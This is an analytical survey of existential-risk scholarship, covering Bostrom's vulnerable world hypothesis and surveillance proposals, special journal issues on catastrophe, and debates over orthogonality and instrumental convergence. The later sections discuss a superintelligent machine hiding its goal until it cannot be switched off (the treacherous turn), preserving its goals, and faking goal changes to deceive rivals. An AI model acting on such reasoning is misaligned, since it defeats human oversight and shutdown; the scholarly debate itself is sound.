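One argument Bostrom gives for openness is that outsiders can help check a system's safety. Developers get more objective feedback on how well a system works than on whether it is safe, so they can probably fool themselves more easily about its safety. Outside scrutiny should therefore do more for safety than for performance.

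Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities could help governments prepare but could also intensify the race. Openness about code and science is probably beneficial while advanced AI is far off but may become dangerous when it is close.

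This suggests that a laboratory should start open and become closed later, but Bostrom points out that outsiders have no reason to treat openness as a promise to share the benefits if the laboratory can withdraw it when it matters.

The article contains no data on how laboratories behave, and Bostrom calls its conclusions tentative. AI safety researchers disagreed on the subject when the article first circulated. In *Clopen AI* (2016), an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Viktoriya Krakovna noted that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

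### The urn of inventions

Bostrom briefly compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn in the 2013 article, and he built *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) on the image. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

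To show how lucky humanity may have been, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the method secret. But he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later, someone would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

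Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few of them, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade, which is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

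Bostrom does not claim to prove the hypothesis. He leaves it open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about |
| Type 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do |
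| Type 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from doing a little damage |
| Type 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden and disastrous flaw |

Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of exotic matter that a physics experiment might create and that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists consider this almost impossible, but experts sometimes miscalculate. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

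AI has a small place among these dangers. In a note, Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world example of type 2a because, as in the openness article, a leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take the risk. AI has a much larger role in the remedies he discusses.

### Surveillance and global governance

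In principle, people could stabilise a vulnerable world by restricting technology, changing motives, policing much more effectively or strengthening global governance. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. He instead supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development.

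Bostrom expects that changing people's motives would do little to reduce risk, at least from technologies that make mass destruction easy. Nobody knows whether it would take one malicious person, a hundred or many thousands for a given black ball to devastate civilisation. If each power of ten in that range is about equally likely, halving the number of such people covers only about a third of one power of ten, so he estimates that the risk would fall by only 5% or 10%.

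That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon, named after Jeremy Bentham's prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings live and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. That is true for GDP measured by purchasing power, but at market exchange rates the total cost of roughly $1.1 trillion would have been slightly more than 1% of GDP in 2019.

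The Panopticon is a response to type 1 dangers, and Bostrom doubts it would do much about rivalry between states. It might even make war more likely, because states with more control over their citizens can fight harder. To prevent a safe first strike or a race to superintelligence, he considers global governance strong enough to ban the dangerous act and inspect for compliance. Some vulnerabilities, such as a cheap engineered disease, would need both the Panopticon and global governance, since a single state that refused to watch its own citizens could endanger everyone.

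Waiting for clear evidence before building such a surveillance system might not work, because the system would take years to build, while a scientist could publish a dangerous result one week and someone else could post simple instructions the next. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", available to any later government that wanted to use it.

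He hedges all of this heavily. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he thinks readers already know them, and he doesn't judge the overall balance. But *Global Policy* prints a short list of policy implications at the top of its articles, and his includes the statement that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". An official who read only that list would miss most of the hedging.

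In his 2013 article, Bostrom gave a strong reason for caution. He named a repressive world regime as a possible form of permanent stagnation, noted that ubiquitous surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow, and warned that monitoring the world's population would create existential risks of its own. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would be appalling, but the survivors could probably recover. Under maxipok, it makes no sense to accept a higher risk of permanent tyranny to prevent such a disaster. Doing so could make sense if the black ball threatened extinction, or if the extra risk of tyranny was very small. In 2019 Bostrom argued that a careful system built in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny by forestalling a worse system built in a crisis, but he did not try to estimate either risk.

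### Critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* is a friendly reply in the same journal by Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's former co-editor. Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random, when new technologies in fact grow out of existing ones. He proposes that researchers map the "tech tree", the network of possible technologies, to locate the black balls and leave them in the urn. A good car mechanic, he writes, does not need to know every part of a car, but does need a clear picture of which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail.

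He is a little unfair to Bostrom, who suggests adding textures to the balls as clues to their colour, and strings between them so that drawing one invention pulls out others. The map could also be dangerous, because anyone who drew it well enough to show the easiest route to mass destruction would face Szilard's problem of how to warn people about the secret without giving it away.

Ćirković also thinks that Bostrom pays too little attention to why people join the apocalyptic residual. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If Ćirković is right, a surveillance state could radicalise some of the people it was built to catch, and governments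 could reduce the danger by opposing totalitarian movements.

Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, and he does not estimate the size of the fraction. By Bostrom's estimate, even halving the apocalyptic residual would remove at most a tenth of the risk from easy mass destruction. Ćirković's point is more convincing as an objection to the Panopticon than as an alternative to it.

In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry raise a more political objection: this kind of writing, including Bostrom's 2019 article, shows "an implicit preference for the maintenance of order" over messier possibilities. Bostrom could answer that he wants to suppress only acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. But a state that could reliably stop those acts could stop many others too, and he does not explain who would keep it within its limits. He mentions requiring permission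 from several independent bodies before anyone could see the data, but leaves open whether this would work in practice.

Some of the dispute is about what Bostrom claimed. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only against a biological weapon that could kill billions in one use. That reading is too generous to Bostrom, whose list of policy implications covers every invention that puts mass destruction within easy reach. The commenter is right, though, that Bostrom's case for surveillance is conditional. He writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he never gives that probability.

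### One institution or many

Bostrom describes what global governance would have to achieve but says little about what kind of institution could achieve it. In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), also in *Global Policy*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp ask whether countries should govern AI through one central body or through the existing patchwork of organisations. They look for answers in the history of international agreements on trade, security and the environment.

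A central body would have more political weight, and countries would not have to follow many separate negotiations. But large institutions can be slow to act and hard to reform, which is a serious weakness with a technology that changes quickly. They also face a trade-off, because strict rules tend to put countries off joining and weak rules achieve little.

Other considerations could favour either centralised or fragmented governance. In a fragmented system, countries can choose the forum that suits them best, which can let them avoid strict rules but also bypass a body that has stopped working. Separate organisations sometimes learn to coordinate without anyone in charge.

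Cihon and his co-authors conclude that the design of a central body matters more than the choice to have one. They think a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they advise watching whether existing organisations are beginning to coordinate or are inadequate. This advice falls far short of proposing an authority that could make every state halt a race to superintelligence, and the treaties they studied give little reason to expect states to create one quickly.

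## What two special issues of Futures said about AI

The journal *Futures* published two special issues on threats to humanity, in 2015 and 2018, between Bostrom's 2013 and 2019 articles in *Global Policy*. Both covered catastrophe in general. Most of the papers have nothing to do with AI, and several that do matter for AI are about how to compare very different kinds of risk.

### Three papers out of 24

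Baum and Tonn (2015), in *Confronting future catastrophic threats to humanity*, list ten papers besides their editorial. Two are mainly about AI: Milan Ćirković's essay connecting it to the idea that humanity lives in a computer simulation, and Miles Brundage's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They take up nine of the issue's 96 pages. A paper by Andy Majot and Roman Yampolskiy is about quantum computers that could break current encryption and let governments spy on everyone. The other seven deal with public opinion, refuges, emergency food, nuclear winter, larger ice caps and the ethics of the far future.

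CSER counts fifteen papers in the 2018 issue and names Adrian Currie as its editor. Currie wrote the introduction with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Only one of the other fourteen is mainly about AI. Its authors worked on ethics for the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme. Three more discuss global catastrophe in general and treat AI as one danger among many. The rest cover subjects such as ecosystem collapse, chemical weapons and the use of criminal law after disasters.

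AI was the main subject of 3 of the 24 papers, while Jehn and colleagues found that about a quarter of the documents on catastrophic risk deal with AI. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a document can deal with AI without being mainly about it. Neither issue had space reserved for AI, since the open call for the first and the Cambridge conference behind the second covered every kind of threat.

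### Ćirković and Brundage in 2015

The theme of the 2015 issue was how to confront catastrophic threats. Neither AI paper had much to offer on that.

Ćirković started from Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated. As Baum and Tonn summarise the essay, Ćirković reasoned that simulating humanity takes more advanced AI than destroying humanity. A civilisation that can run such simulations has therefore already survived dangerous AI, perhaps under a world authority of the kind Bostrom calls a singleton. A singleton able to steer AI away from danger could also steer it away from simulating people. That makes it less likely that humanity is in a simulation, so Ćirković concluded that people should put more effort into preventing disasters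 such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

This works only if singletons prevent simulations almost everywhere. Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, but it runs a million of them, each with as many people as a real history. Simulated people would still outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. The essay also takes the danger from AI as a premise, and its only suggestion for reducing that danger is that a world government might help.

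In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) supported Bostrom's claim that advanced AI is a major threat. He also thought that people often misrepresented the ideas of Bostrom and his famous endorsers, who by then included Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Brundage submitted the review in September 2014, and the journal accepted a revised version in July 2015. He was then at Arizona State University and later worked on policy at OpenAI.

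One of Brundage's criticisms was that Bostrom recommended differential technological development but gave little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how to do it. Bostrom recommended the approach again in 2019. The lack of detail is a serious gap, because the same technique often makes AI safer and speeds up its development. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also easier to sell, which brings in money to build stronger systems.

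### Boring apocalypses

The 2018 issue contained more on this practical question, mostly in papers about all catastrophic risks. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018, reprinted 2024), Liu, Lauta and Maas object that research on existential risk concentrates on single events that could kill everyone directly. They think civilisation could also end slowly, through several ordinary problems that make each other worse, which is how past societies often collapsed.

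They build on disaster researchers' division of a risk into parts, and multiply three of them:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A strong earthquake, for example, is a hazard, but it causes a disaster only if there are buildings in the earthquake zone (exposure) that cannot withstand it (vulnerability). Liu and colleagues use the formula without numbers, to argue that any of the three factors can make a risk existential, so the hazard need not be spectacular.

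They then sort vulnerabilities by their source. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from failing to act (the world has no system for deflecting asteroids), from carelessness (computers everywhere use chips with the same security flaws) or from a deliberate choice. Their main example of a deliberate one is a nuclear force that can launch on warning, because a state that keeps one accepts a higher risk of accidental war to be ready to fire.

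Liu and colleagues argue that the usual debate about AI is too narrow. Researchers mostly ask when superintelligence will arrive and how to align its goals with human ones. Liu and colleagues call this work necessary, but point out that much weaker systems could also contribute to a catastrophe. Their example is AI surveillance, which could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a totalitarian regime find and suppress its opponents. It could also reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons, which would weaken deterrence, because a country that might lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to fire them early.

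They also describe a slower route to disaster. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda would not end civilisation by themselves, but they could make people distrust technology and each other. Governments might then pass hasty laws at home and cooperate less abroad, leaving the world less able to deal with engineered diseases, climate change and AI.

Liu and colleagues also warn that governments may use technical solutions to avoid harder political changes, by funding international research on AI safety as a symbolic gesture and calling the problem solved. Technical researchers could fairly reply that governments can do both, and that a symbolic gesture is better than nothing if it funds useful research. The warning applies best to officials who already wanted to avoid political change.

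The scheme handles AI badly. Liu and colleagues call AI a technology that poses a hazard, list it under exposure, and list "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" among the vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose. The last choice is strange, since a developer might knowingly risk building a misaligned system but would hardly want one. Liu and colleagues also accept that some hazards are so enormous that vulnerability and exposure barely matter, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. They do not say whether superintelligence is one of these hazards. If it is, the formula is of little use to a government thinking about AI takeover, though it is still useful for the weaker systems in their examples.

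### A classification by systems, spread and failure

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) instead break a catastrophe down by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or limit it. A critical system is anything whose serious disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These range from physical conditions and the human body to food supply and health care.

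Avin and colleagues' classification table covers eight scenarios, and the only one about AI is "weaponised artificial intelligence". They do not work through it in the text, but their categories are easy to apply. For example, a military might build an AI program that finds and exploits weaknesses in enemy computer networks, and the program might escape and keep copying itself. In the table, this case appears beside the asteroid they use as their own example.

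| Question | Asteroid impact | Escaped AI cyberweapon |
|---|---|---|
| Which critical system fails? | Food production, because dust blocks the sunlight | Electricity and water supply, and then hospitals and food distribution |
| How does the failure spread? | The dust travels around the world in the air | The program copies itself over the internet |
| Why did nobody prevent it? | Nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid | The military tested the program badly, and no treaty restricted such weapons |

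Avin and colleagues divide failures of prevention into four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond any one institution. In the AI case, an engineer might dismiss an odd test result, and colleagues might not want to challenge a popular project. The office that wanted the weapon might also have certified it as safe, an institutional failure like the one Avin and colleagues describe at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where the authorities that promoted nuclear power also supervised it. At the highest level, there might be no international body with the right to inspect the program.

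The classification is most useful for finding measures that help against several dangers. Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. The paper also considers "digital resilience", making critical computer systems able to withstand errors and attacks. Manual controls at power stations, for example, would limit the damage from the escaped program, human hackers and ordinary software faults, so a government could justify them without settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.

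The scheme also shows which experts to consult. For the escaped program, they would include power engineers, hospital managers and lawyers as well as computer scientists.

Avin and colleagues admit that they could not fit the failures of prevention into their table, because every scenario would split into many. A pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident calls for different policies from one that starts with poor monitoring of animals. "Weaponised AI" would split in the same way into a deliberate attack, an accidental release and a theft, and most of the decisions open to a government concern these differences.

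AI takeover is harder than a weapon to fit into Avin and colleagues' scheme. Unlike an asteroid, a capable AI system could notice which critical systems people had protected and attack others. A takeover might also not damage any critical system. If AI systems controlled the world but kept everyone fed and healthy, people might have permanently lost their future without any of the usual signs of disaster. Bostrom would probably call that a flawed realisation, but Avin and colleagues designed their scheme for threats to survival. The phrase "in its current form" might be just broad enough to cover this case.

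### AI on a colour scale

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2017) wanted a simpler way for officials and the public to compare risks. Their *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* adapts the Torino scale, which astronomers use to rate the danger from asteroids. They gave each risk one of six colours, based mainly on the chance that it will cause human extinction within 100 years. Each colour also stands for a level of action from an earlier list by Bruce Tonn and a colleague.

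| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Large asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Eruption of a supervolcano |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
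| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control and strict regulation | AI control problem |
| Purple | Imminent | Economy on an extreme war footing | A world war about to begin |

Turchin and Denkenberger rate only AI red. They use wide probability bands because they think precise figures for such risks are meaningless and would hardly change the right response. For example, they say people would do nearly the same thing about an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting Earth as about one with a 25% chance. But on their scale, a 5% chance of extinction is orange and a 25% chance is red, and the actions for the two colors are very different.

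Their numbers for AI are also inconsistent. In the preprint's combined chart, which covers disasters of different sizes, they put the chance of a catastrophe from non-aligned AI at 1% to 10%, which would be orange in the table above. The red rating may reflect severity, since the chart lists the outcome as the end of all life on Earth and they allow a colour to be raised for severity. They also admit that experts' estimates for AI run from "inevitable" to "impossible", and suggest that people could agree to call it red. They support the rating by saying that AI is widely recognised as the most serious existential risk and citing writers who had warned about it, which gives an official who doesn't already trust those writers little reason to accept the colour.

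Most of the actions for a red risk also make little sense for AI. Rationing and population control might slow environmental collapse, but they would not stop a company from training a dangerous system. Strict regulation is the only one of these actions that applies.

Turchin and Denkenberger say they would rate AI purple if they could be sure that human-level AI would appear within a century and would probably be harmful. In most surveys, experts now give at least even odds that it will arrive well within that time, so the colour would depend mostly on whether it would probably be harmful. Even if both conditions were met, purple would fit poorly with their rule that it is for dangers that have started or could start at any moment.

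Beard, Rowe and Fox later reviewed, in the same journal, the methods used to estimate probabilities like these. With the colours, someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity can at least see at a glance that Turchin and Denkenberger disagree.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that games could also help people discuss such risks. They mentioned two computer games that feature AI, both recent at the time. In *Universal Paperclips*, the player is an AI that turns more and more of the world into paperclips. The other is a version of the strategy game *Civilization V*, modified under Shahar Avin's guidance to add advanced AI.

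### Was talk of general AI premature?

The only paper in the 2018 issue that was mainly about AI came from people who doubted that general AI deserved so much attention. Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018) worked on ethics and foresight inside the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European Commission programme to build computing tools for brain science. The project also supported brain-inspired computing, so it could have contributed to advanced AI. *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* uses machine intelligence as a case study of how such a project deals with ethical questions, from existential risk to the nearer harms of specialised AI.

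Aicardi and colleagues, quoted by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, call the growing speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and say it diverts attention from the more pressing problems of specialised systems that were spreading quickly. This view was not unusual in 2018, when surveys of researchers typically put human-level AI several decades away. Forecasters on Metaculus now expect AGI much sooner, so it is harder to defend calling the speculation premature.

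The complaint about attention does not depend on dates. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree that too much interest in one kind of risk can blind people to others, but reply that studying different risks "needn't be a zero-sum game". They think work on near-term technology can also help with long-term dangers, because it gets scientists and the public used to discussing where a technology is going and brings in the right expertise early, so people are more likely to notice a serious problem and act on it.

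This is plausible when the same habits help with both kinds of problem. A project that regularly asks outsiders to check its AI systems for bias could also ask them to check for dangerous abilities. But the editors offer no evidence that attention works this way. Money and senior officials' time are limited, and a ministry that spends a year on a facial recognition law may do nothing else about AI that year. Aicardi and colleagues' claim has a similar weakness. It assumes that people speculating about general AI would otherwise be working on specialised AI, but some would presumably have left the subject.

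### From general AI to transformative AI

Later work in *Futures* offered a way around part of this dispute. In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher on AI policy, take up his earlier complaint about vague terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and argue that they also draw attention to the wrong thing. AI could change society enormously without matching people at everything. They prefer the term "transformative AI", which funders and forecasters were already using, and divide it into three levels:

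- Narrowly transformative AI causes practically irreversible change in one area of life, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
- Transformative AI causes practically irreversible change across most important parts of society, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

These definitions suit both sides of the 2018 argument fairly well. Aicardi and colleagues could use the lower two levels to discuss specialised systems, and people worried about superintelligence could discuss the highest level without first agreeing on what counts as general intelligence. The definitions also suit the readers of *Futures*, who are more interested in how society changes than in how machines compare with human minds.

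But the levels measure how much AI changes society, not how much harm it does. A cure for most diseases and a permanent dictatorship could both be radically transformative. The escaped cyberweapon could kill millions of people and still not reach even the lowest level, because the change would not be irreversible if the survivors rebuilt their power stations and carried on much as before.

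## What the 2019 special issue of Foresight argued about AI

*Foresight* published an issue on existential risk in March 2019, the year after the second *Futures* issue, and gave AI a larger share of it than *Futures* had. The guest editors were Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, and Catherine Rhodes of CSER. In their *Guest editorial*, Häggström and Rhodes (2019) trace the issue to a research programme in Gothenburg in autumn 2017, where visitors from many disciplines held daily seminars for two months. Anders Sandberg of FHI was the programme's scientific leader.

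Ten papers passed peer review. The editors describe three as dealing specifically with AI, the same number as in the 24 papers of the two *Futures* issues. The contents page, Foresight's *Existential risk to humanity*, lists them along with a fourth paper that weighs AI against another danger:

- *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy;
- *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, by Häggström himself;
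- *The intelligence explosion revisited*, by Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg;
- *When two existential risks are better than one*, by the economist James Miller.

AI also appears in some of the broader papers. Phil Torres names it as one of three major classes of danger, alongside environmental damage and the spread of powerful weapons. Seth Baum and 13 co-authors consider it as part of the whole future of civilisation. The issue drew on a small group of writers, and seven of these 14 also wrote or co-wrote another paper in it.

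### What a superintelligent machine would want

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Häggström (2020) complains in a blog post, *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, that academics almost entirely ignored this prediction for half a century. In his *Foresight* paper, he sets aside how soon or how suddenly machines might take control. He assumes that people have already lost control of a superintelligent machine and asks what it would try to do.

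The theory he examines comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Nick Bostrom. It distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. It makes two claims.

The orthogonality thesis, as stated in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The usual illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. "Intelligence" here means skill at reaching goals, and that skill does not determine which goals an agent has. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) links the thesis to David Hume's view that reason is the slave of the passions, and concludes that good goals will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter.

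The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. We can guess that a stranger would like to be healthy and have money, because both help with almost anything she might want. A machine that makes paperclips can make more of them if it stays switched on, gets better at planning and has more metal and energy, and the same things would help a machine that proves theorems. Omohundro (2008) concluded in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with harmless goals may still cause harm.

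The machine would also try to keep its final goal. If the paperclip machine considered making thumbtacks instead, it could judge the change only by how many paperclips would result. Switching would almost certainly lead to fewer, so it wouldn't switch.

If people might turn the machine off once they understood its goal, it also has a reason to hide that goal until they can no longer turn it off. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The philosopher John Danaher pointed out that good behaviour by an AI system would then be poor evidence that the system is safe.

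Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent machine's goals could have nothing to do with human welfare. The convergence thesis suggests that most such goals would bring the machine into conflict with people over resources and control. Häggström thought these predictions were useful only for judging what might plausibly happen, and he wrote that the two theses lack the precision of mathematical theorems.

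### Häggström's four challenges

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) looks for weaknesses in a theory he broadly accepts. He examines goals that contradict themselves, a challenge from physics, the possibility of objective moral truth, and the messiness of human motives. He judges the criticisms together to be "far from conclusive", but thinks they justify caution about the theory's predictions and further work on its foundations.

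The contradictions come from goals that refer to the machine's own mind. Bostrom had already given the example of a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to be stupid. If it succeeds, it is no longer superintelligent, so it cannot keep both the goal and the intelligence for long. The example refutes the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. But Bostrom wrote "more or less any", and it is hard to see why anyone would build such a machine, so the example barely weakens the theory as a guide to real dangers.

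Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, raises the challenge from physics in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014). He starts from the view that everything is an arrangement of elementary particles, so a goal for a superintelligent machine should specify which arrangements are better than others. People instead state their goals in words such as "life" and "meaning", which have no agreed physical definition. A machine told to protect human life, for example, would have to decide whether a frozen embryo counts, or a copy of somebody's mind running on a computer.

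This is a problem for orthogonality because a goal that seems clear to the designers may turn out not to describe anything definite once the machine understands the world better. A goal about paperclips would probably survive this change better than a goal about happiness. The challenge weakens the theory but doesn't make the future look safer, and Tegmark himself warned that the future is unlikely to contain humans unless people can say rigorously how the particles should be arranged.

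Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is true, a superintelligent machine might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, a later paper that builds on the *Foresight* one, explains why realism alone would not be enough. Three things would have to be true:

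- there is an objectively true morality;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is;
- any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it must act on it.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts, and the last one seems the most doubtful. If the true morality were the Ten Commandments, the paperclip machine could work out that killing everyone would break them and still not care, just as a person can know a religion's rules without following them.

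Häggström is sceptical of the combination but does not rule it out. He concludes that it makes catastrophe less likely but still possible. He adds that even a machine that followed the true morality might not spare humanity. If only the total amount of pleasure mattered morally, the machine would have a strong reason to replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

People are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study, and they do not fit the theory of universal drives well. Many try out one aim in life after another, and some want neither wealth nor power. *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier critique of Omohundro, cites as counter-evidence that some people don't try to improve themselves and many reject high-powered careers. Anyone who believes in universal drives therefore has to assume either that superintelligent machines would differ from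 many humans, or that those humans would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent.

In 2021 Häggström answered that human flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion rather than greater intelligence. He argued that a superintelligent machine would know exactly what it wanted. The closest human comparison he gave was a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

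That answer works for a machine given one explicit goal, but it is less convincing for a system that learned its behaviour from human writing and might have picked up some of the human confusion too. If so, the theory could be a poor guide to the first powerful AI systems, which looks like the most serious of the four challenges. In a podcast interview, *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), Häggström also discussed problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. People certainly blur it, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and keeps running because they enjoy it.

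### Would a machine ever change its goal?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a related objection in a 2021 philosophy journal article, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people could not control a superintelligent machine concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. The orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could think about whether its goal was worth having.

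Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine built to win at the board game Go. Believers in the theory think the machine might work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also work out that killing all humans is bad, and they call it arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

Häggström replied that the machine could consider the second thought. But if "bad" means bad for the machine's own goal, killing people is bad only if it leads to fewer wins at Go. The thought is false in that sense, so the machine would reject it. If "bad" means something else, the machine could agree that killing is bad and carry on.

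Häggström was less sure about his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström had replied that a machine that switched goals in this way would never really have had the goal of making paperclips. In 2021 he conceded that this answer was a bit circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind, and the Moral Realism Tall Order would make this assumption false. This is a large concession because goal preservation depends on the same assumption.

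A better-understood reason for a machine to change its goal is how others will react. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, who all wrote for the *Foresight* issue, worked this out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). Suppose a machine that wants to make paperclips promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would waste resources, so the machine won't do it. Alice foresees this and does not help. If the machine could visibly rewrite its goals so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would believe it and help, and it would end up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal.

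This works only if Alice can see the change, at least partly, and the machine would do even better if it could fake the change. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to know this and to look for evidence that is hard to fake. They also show how a series of sensible changes can go wrong. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A powerful third machine, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Giving in makes sense under their new shared goals because peace will produce so many thumbtacks, and so the original paperclip maker ends up with the goal of ridding the universe of paperclips.

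How much this matters depends on how many rivals the machine has and how strong they are. Miller and colleagues think orthogonality holds fully for a machine far more powerful than everyone else, because it has no need to please anybody. A machine with a few strong rivals would probably adjust its goals somewhat. If a great many equally advanced machines competed just to survive, nearly all of them might end up with almost the same goals, chosen for their effect on the others. A machine that had taken over the world would have no strong rivals, so the exception gives no protection in the case people fear most. Miller and colleagues say their analysis does not weaken the arguments about risk.

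### How far instrumental convergence goes

Häggström asked for more rigorous foundations, which some researchers had already tried to supply. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had published formal models in which agents with various goals gain by acquiring resources. They said the earlier arguments, "while intuitively compelling, are primarily philosophical".

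Later philosophers have been more critical of the thesis. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask what a machine with randomly chosen desires would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that random desires would bias the machine toward particular choices but not guarantee them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading theorems meant to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power.

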